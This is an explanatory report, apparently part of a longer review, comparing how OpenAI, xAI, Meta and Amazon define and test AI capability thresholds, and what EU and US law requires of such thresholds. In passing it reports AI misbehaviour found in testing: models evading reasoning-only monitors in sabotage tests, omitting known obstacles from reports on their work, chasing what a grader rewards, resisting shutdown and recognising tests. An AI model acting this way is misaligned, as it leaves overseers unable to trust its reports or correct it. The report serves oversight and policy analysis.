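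Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data about each model and then decides by "vibes" whether it has crossed a threshold. He concedes that most of these decisions turn out well, but he is more worried about how little time is left to correct a bad one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he reads METR's assessment as implying that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

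## OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

On 17 November 2026, twelve days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the lower of its two thresholds for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, had not. OpenAI had found all three GPT-5.6 models below High in July and GPT-6 Astra below it in September. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good assistant would. This is much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, which requires AI to double the pace of progress.

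### An assistant for every researcher

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined its High threshold for AI self-improvement as an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. A research engineer typically writes the code for experiments, runs them and works out why some fail. The framework's first version had covered self-improvement under "Model Autonomy", along with a model's ability to act unaided for long periods and to copy itself. OpenAI made it a separate category because AI capabilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to track and cause harm that might be impossible to undo.

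The most direct test would be an experiment on OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI would give all of them the tools of 2024, and give each one either a human engineer or the new model as an assistant. It would then compare how much each group got done over several months. The model would reach High if its group did at least as well as the group with human engineers. This would be slow and expensive, few researchers would agree to work with tools two years out of date, and research output is hard to measure.

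Even a clean result would need interpreting, because the framework doesn't say how much an assistant increases a researcher's output. A model would have to save a third of a researcher's working time to match an assistant who increases output by 50 percent, and half to match one who doubles it.

Impact also depends on how a company uses a model. OpenAI initially limited internal use of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Even a very capable model has little impact on "every" researcher if few of them can use it. The fixed baseline is a better feature of the definition because it prevents "risk creep".

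### Critical requires five times the speed

The Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024.

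The lagging indicator defines the required speed fairly precisely, but not what counts as a generation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If that step was a generation, OpenAI was moving a little under twice as fast as in 2024, well short of the required five times. If it was half a generation, the pace had not changed. Release dates are also a poor guide to how long the work took.

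OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator only late, as with Anthropic's doubling, because three months at the required speed would bring as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. The leading indicator is meant to give earlier warning. To test for it, OpenAI could give a model and some of its best scientists the same open research problems and equal computing power, then have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. The framework doesn't specify such a test or a passing score.

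Critical carries the same duty to halt development as in biology and cybersecurity, whereas High requires only strong security controls.

### Five tests and one cut-off

OpenAI introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It dropped older tests for two reasons, which it repeated in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Models were starting to saturate Monorepo-Bench, and OPQA contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so a low OPQA score might have reflected the questions more than the model's ability.

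| Test | Task | Comparison | Cut-off in the card's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | Experienced researchers had taken hours to days | Mentioned, without a value |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | A baseline program | None |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | Best human solution, 72.38% | None |
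| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours | A version already tuned to follow instructions | None |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning contest problems | A set of strong reference solutions | None |

Debugging is the test closest to an assistant's job. OpenAI expects debugging to be an "early bellwether" because many bugs require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. In the six tasks that concern misalignment, the model isn't told what to look for and has to rediscover misbehaviour, or a faulty training environment, that OpenAI had found in its own experiments.

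KernelGen tests models on kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. The model must produce correct results faster than the baseline, and it fails if it cheats, for instance by moving the work to a different processor. Faster kernels can matter a lot to research. If a kernel takes up 40 percent of a training run and a model doubles its speed, the run takes 20 percent less time.

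In NanoGPT, the model has one GPU and tries to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the fraction of the baseline training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A score of 80 percent would be five times as fast, so small gains near the top of the scale represent large gains in speed.

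PostTrainBench Lite covers a later stage of training. The model being tested chooses the data and methods for improving one of three small open models at one of four skills, such as mathematics or programming. It scores 0 if the small model doesn't improve and 1 if the small model matches or beats a tuned reference version. For example, if the small model gets 20 percent on a skill before this training and the reference gets 60 percent, raising the small model to 50 percent scores 0.75. Because scores stop at 1, the test could help show that a model is as good as an engineer, but not that its ability is superhuman.

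MLE-Bench Revised draws on public contests, including a 2025 challenge to predict how cells behave. OpenAI creates the reference solutions with a system that spends extra computing power on each problem, then ranks the model's solutions among them. A high rank means the model does well without the extra computing power, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a mid-career engineer. OpenAI concedes that this version is closer to saturation than the original but considers the results more informative.

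All five tests measure what a model can do alone on a task set by someone else. None measures how much more a researcher gets done with the model, which is what the High threshold is about. Test results can overstate or understate that gain. An agent that fixes most bugs but falsely reports fixing the rest may waste much of the time it saves researchers. One that fixes fewer bugs may still be more useful than a human assistant if fifty copies of it work through the night.

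### GPT-6 Astra stays below High

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test, a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. The text of the card doesn't give the threshold's value.

Astra's score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, so the undisclosed cut-off must have been between 33 and 41. Astra was therefore one to nine bugs short, on a test small enough that luck could account for several. Readers couldn't tell whether this was a near miss or a wide one, which would have called for different preparations. For biology, by contrast, the same card gives a number for every cut-off.

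The test also has no baseline score from typical engineers. OpenAI's researchers eventually solved all 41 bugs, which is how OpenAI knows the answers, but they were often debugging their own experiments and could take as many hours or days as they needed. A mid-career engineer seeing the same bugs for the first time might well solve fewer than 32. OpenAI could find out by giving the test to some of its engineers, as it gave its biology tests to virologists.

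In the rest of the suite, Astra performed "strongly" on kernels and did better than Sol at speeding up small training runs. OpenAI cautioned that the training task was too small to show that Astra could design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's leading models. That caution is fair, but it is less relevant to the High threshold, because OpenAI is unlikely to expect one mid-career assistant to run a frontier training project either.

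### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it

OpenAI's published reason for the November rating is short. In the launch post, quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), OpenAI explained that High "reflects our assessment" that the model's impact equals that of giving each researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer. This restates the definition without "mid-career". OpenAI is equally firm in the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, where it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI called its first High ratings for biology and for hacking precautionary, but this time it went straight from "below" to "meets".

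In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess High from "additional informational assessments". This is an improvement on the September card, which listed five tests together without indicating how much each one counted. The new card also covers the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which, judging by its name, is a version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Such an index could show whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before, which would be useful evidence for the Critical threshold. It is much weaker evidence for High, because a model can improve on many benchmarks without becoming a better assistant.

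A better model, different tests or a lower cut-off could have changed the verdict in under eleven weeks. A better model is the most likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra was at most nine bugs short, and ptd described its successor as considerably more powerful. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published five days later, also points to unusually fast progress. But the other explanations are hard to exclude because the September text doesn't give a cut-off. The new model would have needed to solve one more bug than GPT-6 Astra if the cut-off was 80 percent, and seven more if it was 95 percent. Readers also can't tell from the September text whether a cut-off used in November is the same one.

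The different ratings for Astra and Sol are some evidence that OpenAI did not simply decide it was time to declare the threshold reached. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the two models have the same ratings for hacking and biology, so they differ only in self-improvement. ptd reported that Astra scored 62.1 and Sol 57.3 on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap is moderate, and Sol cost about a quarter as much to run.

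That difference in cost matters if OpenAI means "impact" literally. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Research engineers do plenty of everyday work. OpenAI could run about four copies of Sol for the price of one Astra, so Sol might help OpenAI's researchers as much as Astra does, even though it is the weaker model. The rating makes more sense as a judgement of how difficult a task each model can handle.

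### What changed for security, staff and users

The framework requires a model rated High for self-improvement to have security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. It does not require safeguards against misuse or misalignment at that rating, though it requires both for a model rated High for hacking. The framework had already required the same level of security since July 2025, when OpenAI began treating models as High for biology. GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached Critical for hacking, which required stricter measures. OpenAI would therefore have needed almost all of its precautions even if it had rated the model below High for self-improvement.

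OpenAI released Astra on the day it published the rating. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models, including Sol, and strengthened internal security against malicious people and misaligned models. It also added protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. This makes sense for a model that is good at AI research, because securing the weights doesn't stop someone from copying its abilities through its output. OpenAI did not present the protection as a consequence of the rating.

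A section on threat modelling for AI self-improvement is a clearer sign of new work, since the equivalent part of the GPT-6 Astra card covered only biological and chemical weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the rating, groups the company's safeguards by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. These stages suit the danger well, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, before any customer has access to it.

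In the framework, High also serves as a warning of Critical. OpenAI wrote that by the time a model reached High, it would need to have made "significant progress" on safety research, operations and security to be ready for Critical. It did not list the investments this would take or say how progress would be measured. This is the part of the threshold that might have required something new in November, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has done it.

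Some of the evidence on monitoring is discouraging. According to passages ptd collected from the card, GPT-6.2 Astra can do harder tasks than earlier models without visible reasoning, and it evaded monitors more often in some sabotage tests when they could read only its reasoning. Evasion was rare when the monitors could see everything the model did. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, because a researcher who doesn't hear about a failed check may base the next month of experiments on faulty work. If those experiments concern safety, the error could end up in the evidence that the next model is safe.

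### Whether the rating came late

AI was writing most of OpenAI's code well before November, so a critic could reasonably argue that its researchers had their assistant long before OpenAI acknowledged it. Staff certainly used AI heavily, and for one safety test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew on more than 54,000 tasks they had given Codex, its programming agent.

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence by itself. If a researcher spends 30 percent of the week writing code and a model takes over all of it, the researcher can get at most about 1.4 times as much done. That is slightly less than with an assistant who increases the researcher's output by 50 percent. The actual gain from the model would be smaller, since somebody has to check the code.

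Debugging strengthens the argument. If the same researcher spends another 20 percent of the week on bugs, and a model handles 78 percent of that work, the total saving is about 46 percent of the week, and the researcher could get about 1.8 times as much done. These proportions are invented, and the bugs that a model can't fix are probably the ones that take longest. Still, the example shows that GPT-6 Astra's score is consistent with the model having reached High in September.

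OpenAI's stated reason for caution was that its models solved "only a subset" of difficult bugs that experienced researchers may take hours or days to fix. Here OpenAI seems to have applied a higher standard than its own definition of High, which describes a mid-career assistant. Solving only a subset is a good reason to deny that a model can replace an experienced researcher, but any real mid-career assistant would also solve only a subset.

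Anthropic's staff survey supports the same conclusion, though such estimates are unreliable. The median heavy user of Claude Opus 4.5 reported that their productivity had doubled, which is in effect like gaining a colleague of equal skill. OpenAI has not published a comparable survey or an experiment on its staff. The definition was quite possibly met by September, and perhaps earlier, but nobody has shown that it was.

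OpenAI's wording also leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model reached High for self-improvement earlier. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "first model" to reach Critical for hacking, but GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach High for self-improvement. The difference matters more in this category than in the others, because a model can speed up OpenAI's research without being released. If the threshold is meant as a warning that research is accelerating, OpenAI should announce that a model has reached it when its own staff start using that model.

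A delay of a few months would have done little direct harm, since the required security was already in place. But governments and other companies would have had less warning. The delay might also have hidden how close the next threshold was, which matters because OpenAI has only the time between High and Critical to prepare for a halt.

Mowshowitz found the High rating in GPT-6.2 Astra's card unsurprising and praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". The praise is deserved, because OpenAI could probably have avoided the rating for another release by pointing, as it had in September, to the bugs the model still failed to fix. Mowshowitz considered the extra monitoring and alignment checks worth something but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

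Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) was less favourable about the model itself in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it was extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, and that it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. He called this a "nightmare combination" at a time when companies are automating AI research. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive conceded that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

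His complaint is also relevant to the rating. If a model solves the problem it is given but often misreads the request, tests with a fixed task and an automatic score will overstate its value as an assistant. OpenAI's researchers are presumably better than most customers at giving clear instructions, so the model may still be as useful to them as an engineer. OpenAI could settle this by using its existing records to compare how long similar experiments took its researchers in 2024 with how long they take now.

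## Numerical and outcome-based thresholds at xAI, Meta and Amazon

OpenAI defines its thresholds in words and uses numerical cut-offs as signs that a model may have reached them. From August 2025 until June 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok models, used two numbers as the thresholds themselves. Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe. Amazon defines its thresholds with short descriptions of dangerous abilities and has published no cut-offs for them.

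### xAI's two numbers

xAI (2025), in the December version of its framework, set one limit for each of the two kinds of risk it covered. For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio. For loss of control, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The August version had the same limits. xAI called them its criteria for accepting the risk of deployment, so it was not supposed to deploy a model that failed either one.

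These limits are precise, but neither measures what a model can do. The answer rate measures how often the safeguards fail, so a model with expert knowledge of biology would pass the test if it answered 4 percent of the restricted questions correctly, and one that knows no biology would fail if it tried to answer a tenth of them. xAI's limits covered only whether a model is acceptable to release, the second of the two judgements that the Frontier Model Forum found in most frameworks.

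xAI did test capability. Its list included the Virology Capabilities Test, BioLP-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge called WMDP, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. But it attached no limit to any of them, so a Grok model could have outscored every virologist without reaching a threshold. A company can also lower its answer rate with more refusal training, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model for anyone who steals the weights.

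A reasonable defence of this approach is that xAI ran filters for dangerous biology and chemistry without waiting for a model to cross a capability threshold. If a company assumes that its models are dangerous and keeps the safeguards on, what matters is whether the safeguards work. The limit then has to test them rigorously, and it is not clear that 1 in 20 did. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't specify whether the rate applied with or without jailbreaks.

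Whether a system meets a numerical limit can depend on the type of attack used to test it. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), automated attackers seeking help with hacking got past the deployed system's defences 1.2 percent of the time with a single message and 6.9 percent of the time in conversations of up to ten turns. The system would therefore pass a 1-in-20 limit if tested with single messages but fail it if tested with longer conversations. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of success, which is within that limit, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 20 attempts.

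The MASK limit has a similar fault. It is based on how often a model lies, but whether people lose control of an AI system depends largely on what it can do, such as evading monitors or copying itself to other computers. A model with expert hacking skills that lies 40 percent of the time would pass, while a weak chatbot that lies 60 percent of the time would fail.

xAI's handling of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, suggests that the number didn't bind the company either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI as writing that the model's MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because few people would use it as a general assistant. The commentary objects that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use. xAI would hardly have needed this explanation if the model had been comfortably within the limit. It also did not say whether it had met the limit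 on restricted queries.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that this more recent model refuses "almost all harmful requests in chat mode", even when attacked with a set of single-turn jailbreak templates. Such attacks are probably easier to resist than attacks spread over a long conversation.

In its comparison of the 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. xAI listed safeguards in general terms without explaining how a test result would trigger or change them. Exceeding a limit would have blocked deployment until the rate came down, but would not have required better security or slower development.

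xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the framework that took effect on 30 June. The new version covers more dangers, including manipulation, and allows for better evidence, such as uplift studies. It refers to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" without defining them, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The old limits measured the wrong thing, but outsiders could at least compare a published score with them. The new framework gives no score that would count as too high.

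This matters most for hacking. In December xAI wrote that outside tests had placed its models below the level of a human professional, so it relied on basic refusal training to prevent cyberattacks. Six months later it wrote that frontier models working as agents could already give "meaningful uplift" in reconnaissance, exploit development and running attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their thresholds in very similar words, but xAI was describing risks in general and did not declare that any model had crossed a threshold. xAI now describes filters and monitoring against cyber misuse, but readers cannot tell whether a test result prompted them.

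### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026) starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties. Each outcome must be devastating, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta must also be able to trace a path to the outcome, which it calls a threat scenario, and simulate part of that path.

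Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It reaches Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if its release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough in the planned setting. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome, but deciding what is material also requires judgement.

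The main standard in Meta's first version, from February 2025, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. That was very hard to meet, because an attacker can often turn to a rival's model or a human expert. The new standard is much easier to meet, but Meta also made the consequences milder. It changed the measure for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change for Critical is smaller than it looks, since the old text, which METR quotes, promised to stop development only if the risk "cannot be mitigated".

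Three weeks after the revision, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* said that the new model had probably reached High for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. It also could not rule out High for a variant, Muse Spark Contemplating. In July, Meta kept the High rating for chemical and biological weapons for Muse Spark 1.1 and said it could not rule out High for hacking.

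Version 2 of the framework contains several numbers, some of which Meta describes as illustrative. Readers can compare these numbers with the scores in the April and July reports.

| Meta's limit | What it decides | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% success within ten attempts in any category of simple hacking challenges | Whether harder tests are needed | 79.0% on Cybench overall | 97.0% on Cybench overall |
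| At least one realistic network attack completed within ten attempts, with no alerts | High for hacking | 0 of 10 scenarios | 1 of 10, once in 20 attempts |
| At least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a biosecurity test | Whether safeguards suffice | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| At least 40% on BioTIER under every attack tried | Whether safeguards suffice | – | 96.8% on average |
| At least 40% honesty on MASK | Whether the model's tendencies are acceptable | 89.1% | 95.7% |
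| At most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents | Whether the model's tendencies are acceptable | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Meta's use of refusal rates is more sensible than xAI's. Meta first rates the danger of a version of the model without refusal training or other safeguards, so a model cannot avoid the High rating by refusing more questions. Meta uses BioTIER only to check the protections that a dangerous model needs.

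Numerical thresholds can still be set at the wrong level. A system could let 60 percent of attacks through and still meet the 40 percent limit. On the test of misaligned behaviour, the April model scored 47.7 percent, just inside the limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta acknowledged that, in controlled settings, the model showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist shutdown. The July score of 1.1 percent is a large improvement if it reflects how the model behaves in real use. But the model's score on a test of situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1 percent, so it may have become better at recognising tests. The research group Apollo Research had already found that the April model recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined.

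### Whether a test can show a contribution

A hacking test can come fairly close to showing a model's contribution. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Testers can ask a model to attack such software in a laboratory, and Meta would count working code that exploits a critical flaw as evidence for High. OpenAI's browser trial with GPT-6 Astra produced this kind of evidence.

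The results for Muse Spark 1.1 were much less clear. It scored high enough on the simple challenges, but so had the April model, whose overall score of 79 percent means that it scored above 75 percent in at least one category. Meta had kept the April model below High because it completed none of the ten harder scenarios, which involve attacks across several connected computers. Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of them, once in 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 20 on that scenario has about a 40 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, so under Meta's ten-attempt rule, whether such a model reaches High could depend on luck. The rule also requires that no alert goes off, and Meta did not say whether one did.

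Other results showed steady progress from a low level. Muse Spark 1.1 gained a foothold in six of the ten networks, up from three, and moved deeper into four, up from none. But it turned only 5 of 869 known flaws into working attacks within two hours, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol managed 216. Meta's precautionary designation was therefore quite cautious, because a company that wanted to keep the model below High could easily have treated one success in 200 attempts across the ten scenarios as noise.

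For biological weapons, Meta relies on the same kinds of proxy evaluation as other companies. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. It also scored 63.2 percent on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, up from 54.1 percent in April. These scores make it hard to rule out that the model could contribute to an attack, but they don't show that it could. Meta blurs this difference in its July report, writing in some places that the model reached the threshold and in others that Meta "cannot rule out" that it has.

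A larger trial would not show whether a model had crossed Meta's threshold unless Meta also kept its baseline constant. Meta's hacking scenarios compare an attacker who has a frontier model with a world that has no frontier models. But its definition of an uplift study gives the control group "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet. That baseline rises as new models are released, which allows "risk creep", where total risk grows even though each model adds little to the one before.

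The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's 2025 framework withheld the detailed steps of each threat scenario for security reasons and had no indicators for judging whether safeguards were good enough. The BioTIER limits partly address the lack of indicators, but Meta still withholds the steps, so outsiders can't check whether its tests cover the ones that matter.

Meta's most original threshold concerns the speed of AI progress. Meta would treat progress as "substantially accelerating" if a model reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. This would have to happen on at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Unlike Google, which uses almost the same phrase without defining it, Meta gives a test that anyone could check from public records. But how quickly models reach the top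 of a benchmark also depends on how hard it is, so progress would appear faster if designers released easier tests and slower if they responded to better models with much harder ones.

### Amazon's finding of "below"

Amazon has one "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three fields:

- **Weapons:** The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
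- **Hacking:** The model enables a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation.
- **AI research:** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the work of building and deploying frontier models that pose severe risks.

The first two thresholds also require "material uplift" over other publicly available research or tools. If a model reached any of the thresholds, Amazon would not release it to the public until the company had added adequate safeguards. The testers would report the result to senior leaders, who would have to approve the safeguards. The framework doesn't require Amazon to stop developing the model.

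The word "reliably" makes Amazon's weapons threshold hard to reach. A model that raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 percent to 20 percent would be much more dangerous, but the novice would still fail four times out of five, which isn't reliable. Amazon's threshold for AI research is even harder to reach, because the model must make human researchers unnecessary. OpenAI's High threshold requires only the equivalent of a good assistant for each researcher.

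*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) found that Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's most capable reasoning models, was below all three thresholds. The paper gives scores for most of the automated tests but no cut-offs, so readers can't calculate how far below the thresholds it was. For example, the model scored 29 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is above Anthropic's cut-off of 22.1 percent and just below OpenAI's 31 percent.

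The strongest evidence on weapons came from an uplift study of nearly 800 people by the firm Nemesys Insights. The study placed the model below the overall threshold but found "meaningful" uplift for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring, but did not publish the size of the effect or what result would have crossed the threshold.

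This finding deserved more explanation. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that enabled only radiological weapons would reach it, even if it gave little or no help with chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon's conclusion may well be correct, because improving a written plan is still far short of reliably producing and deploying a weapon. Amazon added safeguards in response to a test result even though it did not declare a threshold crossed.

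The evidence on hacking was clearer. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 Cybench challenges (10 percent) without guidance, while each of its predecessors solved one. Muse Spark 1.1 later solved 92.9 percent in single attempts. Amazon's experts also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on realistic networks and found that it offered only marginal help. Amazon has no cut-off score, which hardly matters while Nova's scores are this low, but it will need one as its models improve.

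For AI research, Amazon used tasks from RE-Bench, which Google also uses. In one, the model had to repair a damaged language model. It identified that the parts had different names in the damaged model and the intact reference copy, but not that they were different sizes, so the repair failed. In another, it designed a series of small language models but did not train one. Krishna and colleagues also gave the transcripts to METR, which agreed that the model was below the threshold. METR based this conclusion mainly on results that Amazon supplied, along with information that helped it rule out severe weaknesses in the elicitation.

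Nova 2.0 Lite is a poor guide to Amazon's newest model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December 2026 with weights that anyone can download. Ergo scored 74.2 percent on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 71.2 percent, but far below Astra on a test of scientific work. Amazon could respond to the radiological finding for Nova by improving the filters and monitoring on its own service, but it cannot do the same for downloaded copies of Ergo.

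## What European and American law requires of thresholds

Companies set their first capability thresholds voluntarily. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to have them, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Only the European rules set conditions that a threshold must meet. The American laws mainly require a company to publish a framework and follow it, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on how vaguely it worded its commitments.

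### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter offers these providers one way to comply. The European Commission (2025) says they "can rely on" it, but they can also comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

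The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, a company may use another criterion, except for the four risks the Code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

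OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, shows how much room these conditions leave. OpenAI calls its hacking tiers "measurable thresholds", but defines them with phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets" and "many" critical systems. The framework mentions performance levels set in advance for its tests but doesn't list them. If wording like this counts as measurable, the condition excludes very little. For manipulation, OpenAI describes no tiers because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It may be right, but the Code makes no exception for this. OpenAI may have given the Commission's AI Office more detail, since signatories must send the office their full frameworks.

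The condition about an unreached tier is more demanding. The top tier for hacking in OpenAI's May framework has the same wording as its Critical threshold, and in September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had met that threshold. OpenAI therefore needs to add a higher tier to satisfy the Code. Its own Preparedness Framework does not require it to add a threshold once its models have passed the highest one.

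Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. None of the American laws requires a comparable estimate.

Suppose 15 of 100 novices succeed in a laboratory trial when using a company's current model, and the company sets its next biological tier at 80 successes. The tier meets the requirements that it be measurable and that no model has reached it. If each new model adds ten successes and the company releases two models a year, an honest forecast would be that a model will reach the tier in about three and a half years. But the company must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office could ask why a model with which 70 of 100 novices succeed would still be acceptable.

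The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and attackers getting around safeguards. It does not specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic had dropped its own sixfold buffer because it could not predict how large a buffer should be, so a fixed number in the Code would have been hard to defend.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. In a report to the AI Office, it must explain that finding and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. It could state those conditions as a test score, which would give the regulator a cut-off to check against the next model, or in general terms.

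CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This slightly overstates the constraint, because a signatory can revise its framework if it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The office would at least see a change that suits the signatory soon after the signatory made it.

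The Commission has had little time to enforce these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can request information, demand access to models or order a recall, a year after the duties began. The AI Act also allows it to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, and the Code is only one way of complying with it, so a badly written tier is not automatically illegal.

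### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that about five to eight companies meet these criteria.

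The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Another is applying safeguards based on those assessments. The developer must also publish a summary of its assessments and their results with each new model.

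New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of California's law, but the New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can also issue regulations, including further publication requirements. That office might be able to make companies publish their cut-offs, which California's law does not require.

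| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What a company must provide | Risk tiers, with reasons | A description of how it defines and assesses thresholds | The same, "in detail" |
| Measurable | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| One threshold above current models | Yes | Not required | Not required |
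| Forecast of reaching it | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

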